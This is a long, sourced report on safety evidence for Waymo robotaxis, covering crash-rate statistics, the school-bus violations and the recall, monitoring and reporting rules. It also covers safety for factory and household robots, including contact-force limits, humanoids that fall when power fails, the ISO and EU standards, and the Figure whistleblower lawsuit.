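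The rule of dividing 3 by the rate works only when there have been no fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the average number of fatal crashes, μ, for which the chance of seeing one or none is 5%. Solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05 gives μ = 4.74, and dividing that by 271.3 million miles gives a limit of 1.75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The table repeats this calculation for two and three fatal crashes.

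| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Rate per 100 million miles | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Chance of so few at the human rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 6% |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 | 15% |

If Waymo's cars were in only one fatal crash, they probably have fewer per mile than human drivers. With two, the evidence falls just short of the usual standard of proof. Three would leave a good deal of doubt, but Waymo would still meet the standard after about 80 million more miles without a fatal crash. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March. At its pace over the following three months, it would drive another 80 million in about five months.

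The human rate is also rough, because it includes lorries and motorcycles and isn't weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Motorcyclists die far more often per mile than people in cars, so a rate for cars alone would probably be lower and harder to beat.

Data on serious injuries are only a limited guide to the risk of death. On these figures, about one in ten of the serious-or-worse crashes expected of human drivers would be fatal. For Waymo, the share is apparently at least one in three. That would be alarming in a large sample, but three crashes that each had a one in ten chance of being fatal would still have a 27% chance of causing at least one death.

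### What a crash count leaves out

These statistics don't include illegally passed school buses, delays to ambulances, or Waymo's 24 recorded entries into closed freeway areas. A crash record can look excellent while the cars repeatedly do something that would eventually kill a worker or a child, particularly if other people have been getting out of the way.

Comparing such behaviour with human driving is much harder. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and stray into roadworks, but the police seldom hear about it if they don't hit anything. Waymo's cars record everything they do, so outsiders may learn about a larger share of their mistakes. A fair comparison would need cameras at a sample of road closures and school bus stops to count violations per hundred robotaxis and per hundred human-driven vehicles.

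Waymo also combines the miles from every software version since driverless service began, because dividing them by version would leave too few to analyse. Most of the miles are recent, with about 79% driven after January 2025. But a faulty update that doubled the injury rate for a week would hardly change an average over 271 million miles. Waymo says it uses its safety case, not this record, to show before release that its cars are safe enough, and uses the crash data to check the safety case afterwards.

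### One company's miles

Other operators have crash counts but no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Tesla reported two injury crashes from its Austin service in July 2025 and none from August until Understanding AI's review in spring 2026. It also removed nearly all the important details from its public reports. How much the months without an injury crash prove depends on how far the cars drove. If they crashed at the rate of Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, they would have had a 20% chance of no injury crashes over 500,000 miles and less than a 1% chance over 2 million.

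Zoox, Avride and May Mobility have the same problem. IIHS found 10 Zoox crashes through 2024 that might have been reported to the police. It recorded none of them as driverless, so they reflect the combined performance of the software and its human supervisors. American reporting rules don't cover robotaxis in Chinese cities. Comparing those robotaxis with Waymo's would require their operators to disclose both driverless mileage and crashes, using matching definitions.

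Cruise's crashes show why Waymo's record can't be used to judge companies whose records are missing. Both companies ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023. Cruise's cars had 38 crashes that year that someone might have reported to the police, most of them in San Francisco. To match Waymo's 2023 crash rate in the city, Cruise's cars would have had to drive about 16 million miles, more than six times as far as Waymo drove there all year. Cruise stopped in October. Waymo's rate is based on only six crashes, so the comparison is rough, but Cruise's rate was probably higher. Broadside collisions also made up a larger share of Cruise's driverless crashes (29%) than of Waymo's (17%).

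A good result for one robotaxi company is weak evidence about another, because the two may use different sensors, maps and training data, and decide differently when a car is ready. Taxi firms that hire from the same city, by contrast, can expect broadly similar drivers. Waymo's own results also call for caution when its operating conditions change. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in Waymo's future locations, and none of the cities in their comparison has much snow.

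Better reporting would at least settle how the companies compare. IIHS wants every operator to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless miles separate from supervised ones. It also wants each federal crash report to show whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before the impact.

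## What can monitoring after release catch, and how fast?

Waymo's crash record took years to build up, but engineers can find problems without waiting for a crash. Every robotaxi records its driving, so the company can search the recordings for mistakes, fix the software and send the fix to the whole fleet within days. How well this protects people depends on which mistakes the company notices and how far its cars drive before it corrects them.

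### From a recording to a repair

Monitoring depends on observability, the extent to which engineers can tell from recorded data what a system perceived, decided and did. A video may show that a robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus. To find out why, engineers also need to know what the software detected, how it predicted each road user would move, what path it planned and whether it contacted remote assistance staff. In December 2025, the US regulator NHTSA demanded most of this information from Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It required video from at least 30 seconds before each school bus violation until at least 30 seconds after it, shown next to renderings of the car's planned path and the predicted movements of everyone nearby. Waymo also had to explain how it first learned of each incident.

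The cars record too much driving for engineers to watch it all. Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, judging by its mileage totals for the end of March and the end of June. At an average of 20 mph, that is 200,000 hours a week, which would take 5,000 people working full time to watch once. Software therefore has to pick out events for engineers to review, such as hard braking, near collisions and calls for remote assistance. Complaints and police citations add others. These triggers are more likely to catch dramatic events and might miss a car that smoothly passes a stopped school bus. Engineers also need to check a random sample of apparently normal driving, or search for encounters with school buses.

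Engineers can replay the sensor data from a recorded event through the software, changing one detail at a time to see which change affects the car's behaviour. Replaying the data through older releases can show when the behaviour began. Finding the cause is harder with a neural network than with ordinary code, because there may be no single faulty line. Engineers can show that one input leads to a bad decision without knowing which other inputs would.

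In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced one school bus fault to two features that each made sense separately. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. Tests of the new predictions alone might well have missed this error, because it became dangerous only in combination with the older feature.

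The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first event that Waymo later attributed to it happened on 22 September. In October engineers analysed a rise in how often the cars passed stopped school buses and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The company tested it and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Installing in stages limits the damage if a fix introduces a new fault, but it leaves the old fault on the road for longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update. The fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered about 16 million miles in that time, compared with the 32 million it would have covered at the 2026 pace.

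To check a repair, engineers have to count how often vehicles encounter the situation as well as how often they make mistakes, as they do with closed freeway lanes. Otherwise, a month with few mistakes around school buses could mean that the repair worked or that the schools were on holiday. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

### Can the car notice by itself?

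A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside the driving software and checks it for signs of possible mistakes. One kind compares a neural network's internal response to a scene with its responses to the training data, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Another kind runs several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Simpler monitors check for physical impossibilities, such as the back half of a bus vanishing while the front half keeps moving. After an alarm, the car can slow down, stop or call remote assistance.

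A monitor is usable only if its false alarms are extremely rare. Researchers often report the share of familiar images a monitor wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. If that share is 5%, a car that checks one scene per second will raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. To raise only one in ten hours of driving, the monitor must flag no more than one familiar scene in 36,000, and at that setting it will also miss more unfamiliar scenes.

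Monitors can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained several models on small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Researchers have since improved these methods, but there is little public evidence about how often robotaxi monitors miss something.

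A detector of unfamiliar inputs isn't designed to catch the recent failures, because in both cases the software registered the hazard and then made a bad decision. The car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had detected the water. The cars affected by Waymo's August release had slowed or stopped for the school bus before driving on. A monitor that keeps the car from moving while a stop arm is out would catch the school bus mistake, but only if somebody thinks of that rule beforehand.

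### Counting mistakes before they hurt anyone

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a safety claim still holds. If a developer claims in its safety case that its cars stay stopped for school buses, the indicator could be illegal passes per 10,000 encounters, with a threshold of one. If the rate rises above one, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

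Crashes are too rare to be a good way of detecting a faulty update. If an update doubled the rate of some kind of crash, an analyst could wait until the fleet had driven far enough to expect 8.5 such crashes at the normal rate, and raise the alarm if there had been 14 or more. Chance alone would produce 14 or more about 5% of the time at the normal rate, and a doubled rate would produce that many about 80% of the time. The table shows how long the wait would be for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, using the crash rates in Waymo's record.

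| Kind of crash | Normal rate per million miles | Normal number per week | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 2.7 | 3 weeks |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 0.026 | 0.10 | 19 months |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.011 | 0.044 | 3.7 years |
| Fatal, assuming one so far | 0.0037 | 0.015 | 11 years |

An analyst who repeated the first test every three weeks would get about one false alarm a year. Allowing only one false alarm in 1,000 checks would lengthen the wait to about eight weeks for injury crashes and nine years for serious ones. If the fault affected a single city with a tenth of the fleet's miles, even a doubling of injury crashes there would take more than seven months to show. A tenfold rise in serious crashes would probably show in about eight weeks.

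Waymo will also have changed its software many times over 3.7 years, so engineers couldn't tell from such a slow count which release was responsible. Comparing the fleet with human drivers wouldn't reveal an increase in injury crashes, because even if the rate doubled to 1.34 per million miles, it would still be far below the human benchmark of 3.77.

Rule violations are much more frequent than serious crashes. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the city's school district filmed Waymos illegally passing school buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025. Waymo's whole fleet drove about 25 million miles in those weeks, and its expected number of serious crashes over that distance was only 0.3. The violations therefore gave a clear warning before the fleet had driven enough miles for the crash count to provide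 one.

An indicator based on a car's own records can miss the worst mistakes, though. If the car fails to recognise a school bus, its records may not include an encounter with one. A camera on the bus avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the car recognising the bus.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Atlanta's school district reported six cases of Waymos passing its stopped buses between May and 11 November 2025. Video of these cases shows a car crossing a double yellow line at least three times, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In September, the local television station WXIA broadcast footage of one case, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

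NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports of an incident on 22 September. A Waymo had come out of a side street and stopped, then driven round the front of a school bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its full left side past the stop arm. The agency thought similar earlier incidents were very likely, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

Austin's school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. The cameras film any vehicle that illegally passes a bus, and the registered owner receives a citation by mail. Philip Koopman points out that the cameras are the main reason so many of the reports come from Austin, while reports from Atlanta depended on somebody happening to see the car (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

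Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The company later said it began installing the fix that day and finished 12 days later. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter, though some of the cars involved may not have received the fix yet. In one of the five, a Waymo drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to a letter from the district (Austin ISD, 2025).

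On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, more than eight hours a day. The company refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Four days later the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused, had a fix, and would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). By 1 December Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation of the school year, a citation the district said came after Waymo's fix.

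Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the repair, but the recall publicly committed Waymo to a description of the defect, a cause and a completion date. Regulators could later check whether the repair had worked.

The August release, which Waymo gave as the cause, explains only some of the incidents. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, and an incident in May came before the release. Before much of this was clear, Koopman described two possible problems. Either the behaviour was old and Waymo had not known about it or dealt with it, or it was new and the company's millions of earlier miles, driven on different software, had not predicted it. Waymo seems to have had both problems.

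### A wrong answer from Michigan

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. At about 7:55 am, the bus was picking up children on the opposite side of East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, but three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed while it waited for a reply. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, followed by the car behind it.

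The headline of *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, overstates what investigators had found, since they were still working out the probable cause. The car's own caution had worked until the agent answered. That answer was plainly wrong, but Waymo was responsible for letting one person's answer settle the matter.

If an agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits for a minute, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. Waymo could therefore require two agents to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, although an unclear picture could easily mislead them both. The car could also stay stopped while its cameras still detect flashing red lights.

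Errors like this are hard to find in a company's records because the exchange may look like a request that staff handled successfully. To find them, someone has to compare the staff's answers with the video. School Bus Fleet reports that the Senate has begun its own investigation of how self-driving companies use remote assistance.

Humans drove the other five vehicles that passed the bus. The Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before it had the cameras. If those passes were spread evenly over a 36-week school year, about 2,400 happened in the weeks when Waymo had 19, which is 0.8% of them. Waymo probably did worse than human drivers, because one robotaxi fleet seems unlikely to have made up that much of the traffic around the city's buses. Koopman estimated very roughly that Waymo's record was ten times as bad as human drivers'.

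A district official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning," and added that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. The comparison is a little unfair, because one person meets far fewer stopped buses than a whole fleet does. But since the cars share the same software, one ticket should be enough to correct all of them.

Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January and that the NTSB is investigating one more case from 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the 2025 repair was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the repair date. If NHTSA counted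 all 25 incidents that the two cities had recorded by mid-November 2025, there were at least 26 more.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that is accurate, it is strong evidence of improvement. Austin had been recording about 1.5 violations a week, so at that rate Waymo would have received about 30 citations there in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the announcement. Having none suggests that the rate has fallen by at least 90%. The statement doesn't cover violations that nobody filmed, and most cities don't have Austin's cameras. Waymo's statement also means the problem lasted about six months after the first event that the company blames on its August release.

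### What companies have to report

NHTSA learned about the Atlanta incident from the media because its Standing General Order, in place since 2021, only requires companies to report crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report a Waymo that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, however close it comes. Investigators learned about the Santa Monica collision from a report under the order, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

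The order also requires companies to report certain crashes in which their car touched nothing but allegedly contributed to a collision between others, for example by braking. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers leaves these crashes out.

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They used to have to report every crash involving a self-driving car, however minor, but can now leave out some, such as a gentle bump from behind. If nobody is hurt, no airbag inflates and no vehicle needs towing, they must report the crash only if it probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, or if the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

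NHTSA explains in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that the one-day reporting rule forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, though the agency often did not follow up until several days later. Companies usually contacted it directly about the most noteworthy crashes anyway. The agency expects the paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Those are fair reasons for allowing five days to report. Dropping reports of minor bumps is a greater loss, because a sudden increase in them could reveal that the cars had started braking unexpectedly. It also means that crash counts from before and after June 2025 are no longer comparable.

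Companies still don't have to report their mileage or fleet size. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, they can also ask the agency to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would want those details to work out why a crash happened. NHTSA can demand far more once it opens an investigation, as it did over the school buses, but it has to hear about the problem first. The draft United Nations rules would go further and make manufacturers monitor their vehicles in service.

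### Who takes the risk while the company learns?

Children in Austin and Atlanta were exposed to the school bus fault while Waymo looked for its cause, and nobody had asked for their consent or their parents'. Critics therefore see monitoring after release as using the public as test subjects. Developers can reply that only this monitoring reveals hazards nobody has thought of, so cars have to encounter them in real traffic before anyone can fix them.

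That is a good reply for smoke or wet concrete, but school buses were a known hazard. All 50 states require drivers to stop for them. The interaction between Waymo's two features was new, but testers can catch a fault without foreseeing its cause. If the fault appeared in 1% of encounters, 300 staged stops with a hired bus would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. Waymo collected data on Austin's school buses in December 2025, after receiving 20 citations.

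Even for a hazard that was truly unknown, the reply justifies only the encounters before the company finds out. After that, the company decides how to continue operating. Waymo's best argument against a pause in Austin is that its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses and crash more often. By Waymo's own benchmark, if human drivers took over a million miles of its driving there, they would have between two and three more injury crashes than Waymo's cars.

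But Koopman notes that Waymo could have protected the children in other ways, by putting safety drivers in its cars during school hours or using the apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers' licences, in which repeated violations would force a company to suspend service or exclude the conditions it can't handle. The points limit would have to allow for mileage, because a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will break more rules than any one person. The main advantage is that someone other than the company would set the limit, before the company had fares to lose by stopping.

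The public also gets more in return for the risk if every developer learns from one company's mistakes. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency wanted to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles and tests to measure them. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. If they include a test with a stopped school bus, the next robotaxi company can check on a test track for the problem Waymo found in Austin.

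## When is failure acceptable for robots in factories, homes and on pavements?

A success rate is a poor guide to a household robot's safety if it counts dropping a cup and falling on a child as one failure each. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, as ISO 26262 does for cars.

Suppose two models of home robot each attempt 50 tasks a day in 10,000 homes. The clumsy model fails at 10% of its tasks, but the worst it does is drop a towel or give up. The steady model fails at 1%, but one failure in 1,000 is a fall, and one fall in ten hits somebody. The steady model would hit about 180 people a year, while the clumsy one would hit nobody.

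Robot designers can limit the severity of accidents in a way that carmakers mostly can't, because many robots don't have to be fast or heavy to be useful. A 40 kg delivery robot at 4 mph has about 64 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne robotaxi at 25 mph has nearly 2,000 times as much. If the worst a robot can do is bruise someone, its developer may have good grounds for releasing it before every fault has been found.

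### Keeping a blow gentle

Factories traditionally kept people and robots apart, and the early deaths happened when someone crossed the boundary. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes three of them. In 1979 a machine in a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan crushed Robert Williams, who had climbed in to fetch parts by hand because the inventory system wasn't working. In 1981 Kenji Urada died after hopping over the fence around a robot arm in a Japanese plant. Unhooking the fence would have cut the power. In 1984 an American worker crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, apparently thinking the robot's back end was safe, and it crushed him.

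A robot without a fence can use sensors to detect people and stop before it reaches them. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot takes 0.1 seconds to detect someone and 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. A robot approaching at 1 metre a second covers another 0.3 metres while it reacts and brakes. It therefore has to detect the person at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error.

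Robots that work within reach of people also need limits on contact. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set maximum forces for each part of the body at roughly the level where contact starts to hurt. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards* explains that ISO has since merged it into ISO 10218-2:2025, part of the main standard for industrial robots, which refers to "collaborative applications" instead of collaborative robots. The new wording makes sense because an arm that is limited to low forces can still be dangerous if it is fitted with a blade.

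The table gives some of the 2016 limits in newtons (N). Ten newtons is about the weight of one kilogram.

| Part of the body | Steady squeeze | Brief knock |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | Not allowed |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

Separate limits on pressure stop a robot from concentrating a permitted force on a sharp edge.

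Engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a mass on a spring. The robot and the body part have a combined effective mass μ, where 1/μ = 1/(robot's mass) + 1/(body part's mass). A collision at speed v has energy ½μv², which goes into compressing the spring. A spring of stiffness k has absorbed F²/(2k) by the time the force reaches the limit F. Setting the two energies equal gives a maximum speed of v = F/√(μk).

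For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. Under the 280 N limit, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg may hit someone's chest at up to 0.84 metres a second, and a 20 kg arm at up to 0.48 metres a second. An 80 kg humanoid that walked into someone with its whole mass could move at no more than 0.34 metres a second, about a quarter of walking pace.

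These limits suit a factory better than a home. The tests behind them used adult volunteers, and a robot arm at the height of an adult's thigh may be level with a toddler's face. In a kitchen, a nudge that would be harmless from a robot's empty hand could be serious if the hand held a knife or a pan of boiling water.

### When switching off is dangerous

The usual last resort for an industrial robot is to cut its power, which leaves an arm bolted to the floor roughly where it was. A humanoid, which can weigh nearly 200 pounds, stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. If its power fails, "it can fall over and crush you", the safety engineer Michele Silva says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

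An 80 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 700 joules when it falls. The chest limit works out at about 1.6 joules, roughly 450 times less. Only part of the fall's energy would go into anyone underneath, but slowing the robot's arms doesn't reduce that energy.

Manufacturers have tried several remedies. The German company Neura Robotics designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse in place. Dexmate, in California, avoids the problem by putting the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the robot's centre of gravity low.

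In September 2026, Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work without the barriers its earlier humanoids needed. Digit 5 uses sensors and AI software to detect people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

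Kneeling while the motors still have power is much safer than falling, but it takes time. If detecting a person and kneeling took two seconds in all, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.2 metres before the robot was down. At a blind corner in a warehouse, the person could easily be closer than that when the robot first detects them. Kneeling also depends on the battery, motors and control software, any of which may have failed.

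The Machinery Regulation leaves room for this approach. It normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors once it has stopped, but allows them to stay powered where the work requires it, provided something monitors the stop. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements. But the regulation also requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation, which is much harder for a robot on two legs. Where current technology can't meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible, and a regulator will have to decide whether the result is close enough.

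### Standards that arrive after the robots

Existing standards don't fully cover these robots. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for robots that help people, doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels. It had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it in about May 2028, Carole Franklin of the American trade body A3 said in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).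 She called that schedule quick for a standard.

It may still be too late for the first large fleets. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to pass 100,000 for the year. The mandatory Chinese standard it describes deals mainly with emotional dependence, privacy and accountability, so it wouldn't do much about falls. ISO 25785-1 won't help in shops or homes either, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access.

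ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for those places. The 2014 edition covered personal care robots. The revision extends to service robots in personal and commercial use, and bases its safety requirements on the conditions of physical contact with people. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* shows that the final draft entered formal approval in July 2025. The revision was still awaiting publication in June 2026.

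ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, but the Machinery Regulation is binding from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must first try to design a hazard out, then guard against whatever remains, then warn users about any risk that is left. They must also allow for easily foreseeable misuse, such as a worker climbing over a rail.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space, and must record the software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning to behave this way. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that it could mean only software that keeps learning after sale, or also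 software that is fixed after training. Most machine learning in use is fixed after training. Under the narrower definition, the software that detects people near a robot could therefore be exempt from compulsory outside assessment.

The EU has moved its requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

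### Twenty successes in twenty trials

Robot demonstrations usually show a task going well, but even a perfect score in a small experiment is weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds in all of 20 trials could still fail one time in seven. If its true success rate is p, its chance of 20 successes in a row is p²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.86. The trials therefore support a reliability of only about 86% at 95% confidence.

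Long tasks make this worse. Clearing a table might take ten steps, and if each succeeds 95% of the time and a failed step ruins the whole job, the robot finishes 0.95¹⁰ of its attempts, or about 60%. To finish 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% at each step. If each step still succeeds 95% of the time, but the robot detects half of its failed steps and can retry each of those once, its completion rate rises to about 77%.

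*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compared robot-control models in blind, randomised trials, typically with 50 real-world attempts at each task. Models trained on many tasks generally did better than models trained on one. A robot that succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts could still have a true success rate anywhere from 66% to 90%.

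Robots perform worse when tasks are long and varied. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested software on 50 simulated household tasks, with ten arrangements of each, and the winning entry scored 26% even with credit for partly finished tasks. Practice on a particular task helps a good deal. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π\*0.6* that training a robot on its own attempts and on human corrections roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso.

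Factory work is easier for robots because the same part arrives in the same place all day. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported in 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant. The target was to place over 99% of them correctly. At exactly 99%, the robots would have misplaced about 900 parts.

These scores don't measure danger directly, but unreliable robots can put people in more danger. When a robot jams or drops a part, somebody usually has to step in and fix the problem. A robot that handles 500 parts and fails at 5% of them brings a person into its space 25 times a shift. Williams died while doing a job that the automated system had failed to do. Researchers' results would be more useful for safety if they reported how many failures were harmless, how many damaged something and how many would have exceeded a contact limit.

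### The people hurt so far

Industrial robots have killed people, though rarely. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths over those 26 years. Makers of humanoid robots told Mint in 2026 that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoid robots.

Two widely shared videos from that year show less serious failures. At an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, a humanoid kicked a child during a martial arts show. The child was not badly hurt and the organisers stopped the show, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. At a Haidilao restaurant in California, an out-of-control robot hit a table and sent dishes and food towards the diners. Both robots were entertaining the public, so ISO 25785-1 would not have covered them.

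On pavements, a robot can seriously endanger people without much force. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, wrote in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* that a delivery robot had blocked the ramp she needed to get out of the road as the lights changed. The robot was standing still, so it would have passed any test of contact force. An older person who trips over a slow robot could break a hip.

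A low number of reported injuries is reassuring only if it is known how many hours the robots have worked near people. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. Even with no serious injuries in that time, the record would rule out only rates above about one serious injury per 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence. Someone who works beside a robot for 2,000 hours a year could still expect a serious injury every 11 years. The earlier models also had to stay behind barriers, so their hours are weak evidence of how safe a robot would be without barriers.

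### The lawsuit against Figure

The most detailed public allegations about the safety of humanoid robots come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him for warning executives that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Figure dismissed him in September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

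Gruendel's complaint alleges that impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. It also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that the gash was three-quarters of an inch deep, while The Rundown Robotics reports a quarter of an inch. Gruendel also claims that executives, including chief executive Brett Adcock, pushed to weaken safety measures. Figure denies the allegations and told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance.

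If the complaint describes the impact tests accurately, they would show that people's safety around F.02 depended on something restraining its strength, such as a barrier, a speed limit or a reliable way of detecting people. That alone wouldn't make the robot unacceptable, because a robot that can carry heavy parts is likely to be strong enough to injure someone badly. The refrigerator incident matters more because, if the account is true, the robot's controls failed to restrain it at least once, and a person standing there could have been hit.

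### What carries over from cars

Robots share some problems with robotaxis. One software flaw can affect a whole fleet, and stopping can be unsafe for a car in a freeway lane or a humanoid on two legs. Robot developers can also start within narrow limits, as robotaxi companies do. Agility's chief business officer told Claims Journal that the way into homes is through industry, where an employer can at least control the floor and train the staff.

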